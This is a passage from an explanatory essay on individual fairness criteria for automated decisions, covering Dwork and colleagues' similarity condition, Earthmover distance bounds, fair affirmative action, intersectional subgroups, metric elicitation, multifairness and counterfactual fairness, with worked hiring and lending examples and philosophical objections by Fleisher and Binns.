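Even with a metric based on interest, most of the people who click may belong to S because more of its members want the product, so a lender could still use the clicks for steering. To prevent this, the condition would also have to apply to the loan offer, with a metric based on ability to repay. The lender would then have to make the same offer to equally creditworthy people whether or not they had clicked.

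### The largest gap between two groups

Dwork and colleagues also used the *Earthmover distance* to work out how far apart the condition lets two groups' selection rates be. Imagine groups S and T as piles of earth with the same total weight, each divided equally among its members' positions. The Earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape the first pile into the second, where moving a share h of the earth from person x to person y takes h × d(x, y) work.

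Dwork and colleagues prove that if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in selection rates that any permitted rule can produce between S and T equals the Earthmover distance between the two groups. The metric must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third person is never shorter than the direct route. The gap can't be larger because each movement of earth pairs two people whose chances of selection differ by at most the distance between them, and the gap between the groups is the average of those differences. Dwork and colleagues use linear programming theory to show that some permitted rule reaches this limit.

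In the employer's case, 60% of Group A and 40% of Group B have the high score. Making the two groups' score distributions match means moving 20% of one group's members a distance of 0.5, so the Earthmover distance is 0.1. The employer's best rule hires 80 people from Group A and 70 from Group B, which is the largest gap allowed.

If two groups contain the same mix of people according to the metric, the distance between them is zero and every permitted rule satisfies parity between them. This holds for subgroups of any size, including ones an auditor has never considered. For example, if Black women and Black men have the same distribution of ability and the metric measures only ability, a rule that gives the women an average 20% chance of a favorable decision and the men a 60% chance breaks the condition. The theorem applies to probabilities, so a small group can still do badly by chance.

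However, an Earthmover distance of zero between marginal groups does not guarantee anything for intersectional subgroups. Suppose an employer's metric puts applicants with long commutes at distance 1 from those with short commutes, and ignores every other difference. In this invented version of the pool of 1,000, a fifth of each marginal group has a long commute:

| | Applicants | Long commute |
|---|---|---|
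| White men | 400 | 106 (26.5%) |
| White women | 400 | 54 (13.5%) |
| Black men | 150 | 4 (2.7%) |
| Black women | 50 | 36 (72%) |
| All men | 550 | 110 (20%) |
| All women | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| All white applicants | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| All Black applicants | 200 | 40 (20%) |

The Earthmover distance is zero between men and women and between Black and white applicants, so every rule that meets the similarity condition satisfies parity for sex and for race. But the distance between Black women and Black men is 0.72 − 0.027, or about 0.69. Rejecting everyone with a long commute meets the condition for every pair of applicants, yet it turns away 72% of Black women and 3% of Black men. An employer that wanted to exclude Black women could therefore do so by persuading whoever sets the metric that commuting time matters.

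### A hostile offer

The condition can also permit a large gap for S as a whole. Dwork and colleagues give an example with two clusters, which might correspond to lower and higher credit scores. People within a cluster are very similar and the clusters are far apart, so the distances here are 0 and 1. With 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Members of S | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-credit cluster | 90 (90%) | 90 (10%) |
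| Higher-credit cluster | 10 (10%) | 810 (90%) |

Turning one group's distribution into the other's means moving 80% of it a distance of 1, so the condition permits a gap of 0.8. Within that limit, a lender could offer better terms to people with higher credit scores, which Dwork and colleagues say seems fair.

A lender that dislikes S could instead send the lower-credit cluster a hostile message designed to drive customers away. The lender would lose 90% of S and only 10% of everyone else. It would still satisfy the condition because everyone in the cluster gets the same message, but a parity rule would have prevented this.

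The metric again determines how much protection people get. If the clusters were only 0.3 apart, the lender could make the hostile message at most 30 percentage points more likely for the lower-credit cluster, and the largest gap between S and everyone else would be 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

### Combining parity and similarity

A regulator might try to require both parity and the similarity condition. In the two-cluster example, let p be the chance of a good offer in the lower-credit cluster and q the chance in the higher-credit one. Parity then requires

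0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q,

which is true only if p = q. The lender would have to ignore credit scores and give everyone the same chance.

Xu and Strohmer prove that, under mild assumptions, the most accurate way to adjust a model's scores to achieve parity violates the similarity condition, unless the scores already satisfied parity. A looser condition is sometimes compatible with parity. It lets the scores of any two people within a set distance of each other differ by up to a fixed amount, even if that distance is zero.

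Dwork and colleagues instead propose what they call *fair affirmative action*. It requires parity between S and everyone else and keeps the similarity condition within each of those groups, but relaxes it between them. The method has two steps:

1. Match each member of S with people outside S, using probabilities where necessary. The matches must spread S evenly over the outsiders, keep the average distance as small as possible and give similar members of S similar matches.
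2. Solve the linear program for the outsiders only, but take account of how each decision would affect the vendor's results for the members of S matched with them. Each member of S then gets the same treatment as the matched outsiders.

In the two-cluster example, 90% of outsiders are in the higher-credit cluster, so 90% of the matches for S must be with them. The 10 members of S in that cluster are matched within it. Each of the other 90 has an 8/9 chance of a match there and a 1/9 chance of one in the lower-credit cluster. If the lender makes the good offer to higher-credit outsiders, the offer now reaches 90% of each group. A hostile message to lower-credit outsiders would reach 10% of each group.

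This remedy gives up equal treatment of similar people across the group boundary. Someone outside S with a lower credit score never gets the good offer, while a member of S with the same score gets it 89% of the time. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average violation, taking the worst comparison for each member of S, is at most the average distance between matched people. Here both averages are 0.8. The remedy therefore gives up more of this equal treatment when the groups differ more. A lender that used it for race or sex in the United States would also face legal limits on adjusting decisions by group.

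If a rule required only parity between groups and similar treatment of similar people within each group, an employer could still hire the weakest members of S and the strongest outsiders, as long as weak and strong applicants were at distance 1. The matching step prevents most of this by pairing strong applicants with strong applicants, as far as their numbers allow.

The table compares the three approaches. In the first two rows, the metric measures only interest or ability. In the last two, the cluster is at distance 1 from everyone else.

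| What the vendor does | Parity for S alone | Similarity condition alone | Combined remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves some members of S and refuses others who are at distance 0 from them | Permitted | Blocked | Blocked |
| Picks the weakest members of S and the strongest outsiders | Permitted | Blocked | Mostly blocked |
| Sends a hostile offer to a cluster that contains most of S | Blocked | Permitted | Blocked |
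| Refuses a cluster that contains most Black women but an average share of S | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The last row is the commuting example, where S is either women or Black applicants. Requiring parity for S does not help, because S already has it.

Dwork and colleagues left open how to handle protected groups that overlap, such as women and Black people. Yang and colleagues later dealt with overlapping groups, but for group fairness criteria. An employer could avoid the overlap by treating Black women, white women, Black men and white men as four separate groups, which Dwork and colleagues expected to be easier to handle. But someone would again have to choose the subgroups in advance.

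### Rare outcomes

Even a short distance between people can allow targeting when an outcome is rare. Suppose people with AIDS are at distance 0.1 from other HIV-positive people. An advertiser could show its ad to 11% of people with AIDS and 1% of the others. The odds of having AIDS would then be 11 times as high among HIV-positive people who see the ad as among HIV-positive people overall.

Dwork and colleagues also describe a stricter version that limits the ratio of two people's probabilities, as differential fairness does for subgroups. At distance 0.1, the ratio can be at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. If 1% of the other HIV-positive people see the ad, at most about 1.1% of people with AIDS can see it. The gap between groups still can't exceed the Earthmover distance, but the largest possible gap may be smaller.

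They did not settle whether a suitable metric would hide sensitive information from advertisers better than parity does. The ratio version would help here, but only if the metric puts people with AIDS close to other HIV-positive people. If it puts the two groups far apart, the advertiser can still single out the people with AIDS.

### Matching on real data

*Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents a practical method that also uses matching. It shows that every model with the same distribution of scores in two groups implicitly pairs members of one group with members of the other who get the same score. A model that pairs very different people can satisfy parity overall while treating subsets unequally.

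Their method therefore pairs people whose recorded data are as similar as possible, then trains the model to give each pair similar scores. They prove a limit on the gap between the two groups within any subset, such as people over 60. The limit is lower when the people in each pair are more alike, but it also depends on how much the two groups differ within that subset, which the method can't control.

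They compared it with three other methods on four standard datasets, drawing 1,000 random subsets from each. Their method produced the fewest unusually large gaps on every dataset. The gains were more modest in a test on Dutch census data, where every model had a gap of 0.12 between men's and women's average scores:

| Gap in average scores | Matching | Other three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Married people | 0.152 | 0.164 to 0.187 |
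| Unmarried people | 0.036 | 0.045 to 0.098 |

When the team converted the scores into yes-or-no decisions, the gap among married people was still 20 percentage points. The method also measures similarity by ordinary distance in the data, so including commuting time would automatically affect who counted as similar. The tests used one protected attribute at a time, so they do not show how Black women would fare.

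### When several advertisers compete

Requiring each vendor separately to treat similar people alike may not be enough. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove that advertisers who each meet this condition can jointly violate it when they compete for the same users.

Suppose two women are equally qualified for a job, but one is a new mother. A job advertiser bids for both. A household goods advertiser bids higher, but it bids for the mother 90% of the time and for the other woman 10%, because mothers are more likely to buy its products. As a result, the mother sees the job ad 10% of the time and the other woman 90%, although they are at distance 0 for the job.

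Parity between men and women can hide this problem. Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, including 40 new mothers, and the household goods advertiser outbids the job advertiser for every new mother. If the job advertiser reaches 30% of everyone else, its ad reaches 30 men and 18 women. It notices the difference and bids more for women until it reaches half of the 60 who are not new mothers. The ad then reaches 30 men and 30 women, but still no new mothers.

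This has the same effect as subset targeting, though neither advertiser intended it. An auditor looking for mistreated subgroups would probably miss it, because the job advertiser may not know who has children and may not be allowed to ask. Applying the similarity condition to the platform's final choice of ads would prevent it, as long as the metric for job ads doesn't depend on parenthood.

Dwork and Ilvento suggest that the platform first pick an advertiser at random, without considering the user, and then apply only that advertiser's rule. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, both women in the first example see the job ad half the time. But the platform shows fewer ads, because the advertiser it picks may not bid. For the woman without children, the ad space is empty 45% of the time. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) describes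 cases in which enforcing the condition separately for every type of ad leaves all users worse off than some alternative that violates it.

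## Can individual fairness work when people disagree about who is similar?

Individual fairness is only as protective as its similarity metric, which determines how differently a vendor may treat any two people. People can agree that similar applicants deserve similar treatment and still disagree about which applicants are similar.

Suppose three people apply to a university. Ana's school coached her for the SAT, an American admissions test, and she scored 1,400. Bea's school offered no coaching, and she scored 1,250. Cleo also scored 1,250, but her school coached her. One metric uses raw scores and puts two applicants 0.5 apart if their scores differ by 150 points. The other does the same after adding 150 points for applicants whose schools offered no coaching, on the view that their scores understate their ability.

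| | Policy 1: raw scores | Policy 2: adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's chance of a place | 90% | 90% |
| Bea's chance | 40% | 90% |
| Cleo's chance | 40% | 40% |
| Under the raw metric | Permitted | Forbidden, because Bea and Cleo are at distance 0 |
| Under the adjusted metric | Forbidden, because Ana and Bea are at distance 0 | Permitted |

Each metric permits the policy that the other forbids. The similarity condition can't determine which metric is right, because it takes the metric as given. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) uses the same two scores for a white and a Black applicant whom a university with an affirmative action policy might consider similar.

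The original proposal for individual fairness included adjustments of this kind. Binns (2019) notes in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that Dwork and colleagues expected a metric to be only society's best approximation to the truth, and that they gave the example of colleges adding points to disadvantaged students' scores.

But adjustments for marginal groups can miss an intersectional subgroup. Suppose that in the pool of 1,000 applicants, the test understates Black women's ability by 120 points and white men's by 15, and overstates Black men's by 40 and white women's by 15. The errors average zero for each sex and each race. A university that estimated separate adjustments for sex and race would add nothing to anyone's score, and its metric would put Black women 0.4 away from equally able applicants with accurate scores.

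### Asking people who is similar

One way to get a metric is to ask someone who understands the task. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, imagines a fair-minded "arbiter" who can recognise similarity but cannot write a formula for it. The arbiter answers easy questions, such as whether Ana is more like Bea or Cleo, and hard ones, such as exactly how far apart Ana and Bea are.

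A pool of 1,000 people contains far too many pairs to ask about. Ilvento's method picks one person as a reference point and uses easy questions to sort everyone else by distance from that person. It then asks a few hard questions to put numbers on the ordering. For 1,000 people this takes roughly 10,000 easy questions and, for a precision of 0.05, a few dozen hard ones. The estimated distance between two people x and y is

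|distance from x to the reference person − distance from y to the reference person|.

The triangle inequality ensures that this estimate can't exceed the true distance, apart from the rounding error. An underestimate is safe because it only makes the similarity condition stricter. But two very different people can be equally far from the reference person, and the vendor would then have to treat them alike. Using several reference people and taking the largest estimate for each pair reduces this problem.

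The method assumes one arbiter, or several who all agree. A looser version lets arbiters give slightly inaccurate distances and call some comparisons too close to decide, but it doesn't help if one arbiter prefers raw scores and another prefers adjusted ones.

The arbiters' metrics are hard to combine. To satisfy both, the university would have to give Bea the same chance as Ana and the same chance as Cleo. Ana and Cleo would then also have equal chances, although both arbiters put them 0.5 apart. Averaging the two metrics would permit chances of 90%, 65% and 40%, which both arbiters would consider unfair.

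In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) ask people to judge pairs of individuals instead of specifying a similarity metric. For each pair, people say whether the two should get equal treatment, whether one should do at least as well as the other, or whether any treatment is acceptable. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that satisfies the answers within a tolerance. The answers don't have to be consistent with one another.

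The researchers showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of records each, drawn from COMPAS data on 5,829 defendants in Florida. Without seeing the outcomes, the students said which pairs deserved equal predictions of reoffending. The researchers then trained a separate model on each student's answers. The error rate was 32% without constraints from these answers, and rose to 50% with the hardest sets to satisfy. Some students' answers allowed much more equal treatment for a small loss of accuracy, while others' could be satisfied only by mixing in random predictions.

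Students who constrained more pairs tended to get less accurate models, with a correlation of about 0.69. But among students with about 16 constraints each, error rates still varied by nearly 8 percentage points. Jung and colleagues attribute this variation to the nature of the constraints. Unless every student saw the same 50 pairs, some of it must also come from which pairs each student saw, so the experiment doesn't cleanly measure how much the students disagreed.

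The team also pooled all 1,432 constraints. A model could be as accurate as the unconstrained one if it was allowed to violate the average constraint by about 25%. The team takes this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty. Dropping those constraints could leave a particular subgroup unprotected, and the study doesn't report whom they concern. The team also acknowledges that the students were not the people COMPAS affects.

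Random pairs are a poor way to learn about small subgroups. In the pool of 1,000, only 1.5% of pairs compare a Black woman with a Black man, so someone who judged 50 pairs would probably see at most one such pair.

Other methods also start from partial judgements. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) uses experts' judgements about which people in a sample of the training data are equally deserving, and treats those judgements as subjective and noisy. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) learns a metric as the first step in training a fair model. According to Fleisher, the data used to learn the metric can include human feedback and hand-picked groups of similar people.

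### Fairness for most pairs

Even with an agreed metric, a developer can check only the people in the training data. A model might treat all of them fairly and still mistreat a small group that the data happened to leave out. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, therefore allow exceptions. If h(x) is a person's chance of a favourable decision, their condition is that, for two people drawn at random,

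probability that |h(x) − h(y)| > d(x, y) + γ is at most α,

where γ is a small tolerance and α is the share of pairs that may be exceptions. They prove that a model that meets this condition on enough training data will very probably come close to meeting it for new people too.

They also show why some relaxation is needed. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they construct a task in which a simple model is perfectly accurate and perfectly fair, but no fast algorithm that guarantees perfect fairness can do much better than guessing. Such an algorithm can't distinguish the real metric from one in which each person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 who should get the opposite decision. This second metric is artificial, so the proof rules out only methods meant to work for every possible metric.

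The exceptions can all fall on one subgroup. In the pool of 1,000, about 9.5% of pairs include exactly one Black woman. With α = 0.1, a model could treat every Black woman unfairly relative to everyone else and still meet the condition.

A smaller α gives real protection. Rothblum and Yona prove that if α₁ × α₂ is at least α, at most a share α₁ of people can be treated unfairly in comparison with more than a share α₂ of the population. With α = 0.005, at most 25 of the 1,000 applicants could be treated unfairly in comparison with more than a fifth of the pool. At least half of the 50 Black women would therefore be treated fairly in comparison with at least four-fifths of the pool. The same would be true of at least half of any other group of 50, including groups nobody had thought of.

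### Metric multifairness

Rothblum and Yona assume that the whole metric is known. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, assume only that experts have estimated the distances for a random sample of pairs. Their criterion, *metric multifairness*, uses a collection of sets of pairs, such as all pairs of one Black woman and one Black man. For every set in the collection, it requires

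average of |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ average of d(x, y) + τ,

where τ is a tolerance.

The condition averages the size of each difference, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel as they do in a selection rate. Suppose everyone in the pool of 1,000 is equally able, and each person's chance of selection is the rate for their subgroup. Men and women both have an average chance of 50%, but the chances of a random man and a random woman differ by 9.7 percentage points on average. With τ = 0.05, comparing men with women would be enough to reveal a problem.

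Real applicants differ in ability, which makes coarse comparisons much weaker. Suppose 80% of group P and 40% of group Q can repay a loan, and the metric sets the distance between two people to 0 if both can repay or neither can, and to 1 otherwise. The average distance between a member of P and a member of Q is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. A lender could give everyone in P a 56% chance of a loan and everyone in Q no chance, and still satisfy the condition for the set of all P–Q pairs. If the collection also includes the set of P–Q pairs in which both people can repay, the lender fails, because the average distance in that set is 0.

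A richer collection therefore gives stronger protection. If the average distance within a set is 0 and τ is 0.02, at least 80% of the pairs in that set must have chances within 0.1 of what the similarity condition allows. But richer collections require more expert judgements. Ignoring constants, the number needed grows as

log(number of sets) / (share of sampled pairs in the smallest set × τ²).

At τ = 0.1, the ten possible pairings of the four subgroups, sampled equally often, require about 2,300 judgements. A collection of every pairing of the 3.5 billion conjunctions of 20 attributes requires about 440,000 if the smallest set makes up 1% of the sample. That is surprisingly few for such a large collection, but a lot of work for a panel of experts.

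Kim and colleagues prove that the number of judgements has to grow roughly this way, or the predictions become nearly useless. Because a limited sample can't protect every large set of pairs, they limit the collection to sets that a simple computation can identify, as multicalibration does. Searching the collection for a violation again amounts to a hard learning problem. Because experts can't judge everyone, someone who turned to individual fairness to avoid choosing subgroups would still have to choose them.

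### Criteria that need no similarity metric

In 2017 Kusner and co-authors proposed *counterfactual fairness*, which compares each person with a hypothetical version of the same person. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if a Black woman's chance of selection would be the same had she been white, or a man, with everything that race and sex influence changed accordingly. To check this, an analyst needs a causal model of how race and sex affect the rest of her record.

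This criterion catches the simplest kind of fairness gerrymandering. Software that accepts only Black men and white women fails it, because a Black woman would have been accepted had she been white. Checking one attribute at a time is enough if the check covers everyone. If changing a Black woman's race doesn't affect the decision, and changing the sex of the resulting white woman doesn't either, then changing both doesn't affect it.

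The causal model then replaces the metric. In the commuting example from the previous section, long commutes were equally common in every marginal group but far more common among Black women. An analyst whose model added an effect of race to an effect of sex would find that neither affected commuting, so rejecting everyone with a long commute would look counterfactually fair. A model that included an interaction could reveal the problem, but only if the analyst accepted that race and sex influence where people live and work. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's doubts about changing someone's sex in a causal diagram while leaving the rest intact also apply here.

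Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, use the fact that many similar decisions are often made about the same person. Internet users are shown many ads, for example, and pupils in New York apply to several schools through one system. They calculate each person's error rate across a range of tasks and require that all but a share β of people have error rates within α of some common level.

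With β = 0 and α = 0.05, the average error rates of any two subgroups can't differ by more than 10 percentage points, no matter how anyone defines the subgroups, which is a strong guarantee for Black women. But with β = 0.05, the exceptions could be exactly the 50 Black women in the pool of 1,000.

Even the strict version of average individual fairness allows targeting, because it counts all errors equally. Suppose every applicant is qualified for ten jobs and the software wrongly rejects each of them for two. It rejects Black women for the two best-paid jobs and everyone else for the two worst-paid. Everyone's error rate is 20%, and so is everyone's false negative rate, which Kearns and colleagues also show how to equalise. To detect the targeting, an auditor would also have to check which jobs the errors affect.

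### Pairs that nobody disputes

Some comparisons require almost no agreement about how to measure similarity. The 2026 studies by Gao and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran tested language models on job candidates whose profiles differed only in name. Most people would put such candidates at distance 0, however they weigh test scores and schools.

The advantage that Vohra and Ravikiran found for candidates listed first is unfair by the same standard, because a candidate's place in a list doesn't indicate ability. Comparing racial groups wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, since candidates of every race can be listed last. An employer could fix it by shuffling the list.

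In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (2025), Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argued that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. Two identical candidates with different chances of selection are such evidence, and a rejected applicant could understand it without knowing any selection rates. A violation of counterfactual fairness is harder to show because it involves a hypothetical applicant whom nobody can observe.

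Tests on identical pairs cover only a small part of what a system does. A model could ignore names and still reject people with long commutes. To judge whether that is fair, someone has to decide if two people with different commutes are similar.

Strict similarity can also forbid practices that many people accept. It rules out fixed cutoffs on a test score (see the previous section). Fleisher cites a similar objection by Johnson and Jordan that treating like cases alike would rule out sharp legal cutoffs, such as a minimum driving age.

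### Fleisher's objections and Binns's reply to the conflict

Fleisher argues that individual fairness can't define fairness, because treating similar people similarly isn't enough to make a decision fair. A university that rejects every applicant treats similar applicants similarly, but capable applicants could still complain of unfair treatment. One might call the university unjust or foolish instead of unfair, but Fleisher thinks this reply only makes the criterion less useful, since it would permit decisions that are plainly wrong.

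His second objection is that averaging many arbiters' judgements removes random mistakes but leaves any bias they share. If most arbiters underrate Black women, a larger panel will only measure the biased view more precisely.

He also argues that the definition is circular. A university could use race to exclude Black applicants because they face racism that makes them less likely to graduate, or use it to correct for unequal access to test preparation. Either policy can satisfy the similarity condition with a suitable metric. The university must already know that the first policy would be unfair in order to reject the metric that permits it.

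The fourth objection is that some values have no common scale. Fleisher imagines an admissions committee that can't decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then raises her SAT score from 1,300 to 1,320, and the committee still can't decide. If being undecided means that two applicants are equally far from an ideal student, then Bridget is as far from the ideal as Claire is with either score. But the higher score brings Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of numbers can represent the committee's view.

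This argument rules out an exact metric in such cases. It is a weaker objection to a cautious metric, because the similarity condition needs only an upper limit on how differently the university may treat Bridget and Claire. The committee could set that limit at 0.1 without ranking them, but it would still have to make a moral judgement about the limit, which is Fleisher's third point.

Binns agrees that what individual fairness requires depends mostly on prior judgements, but concludes that individual and group fairness don't conflict in principle, because each kind of criterion can reflect either of two beliefs about why groups have different scores.

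| Belief about the difference | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from people's own choices | Raw metric | Equal calibration |
| It comes from unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Someone who prefers the raw metric and someone who prefers statistical parity therefore disagree about society, and they would still disagree if both used individual criteria. Their disagreement is partly factual and partly moral. In one of his examples, a bank's records show that women repaid loans late more often than men, perhaps because clerks were more lenient about men's deadlines. The bank could investigate whether the clerks were more lenient, but whether it should then correct for the difference is a moral question.

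Binns also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals in any deep sense. Everyone with the same recorded features gets the same result, so the criterion sorts people into very small groups. Judging someone as an individual would mean considering facts that the system never recorded.

The criteria in each row may rest on the same moral belief, but they don't protect equally well against a vendor looking for loopholes. A university could satisfy statistical parity while admitting the weakest applicants from poor schools and the strongest from rich ones, but the adjusted metric would forbid this.

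Fleisher recommends using individual and group criteria together, partly because group statistics can expose a bias that the arbiters share. Those statistics can expose a shared bias against Black women only if they include Black women as a separate group.
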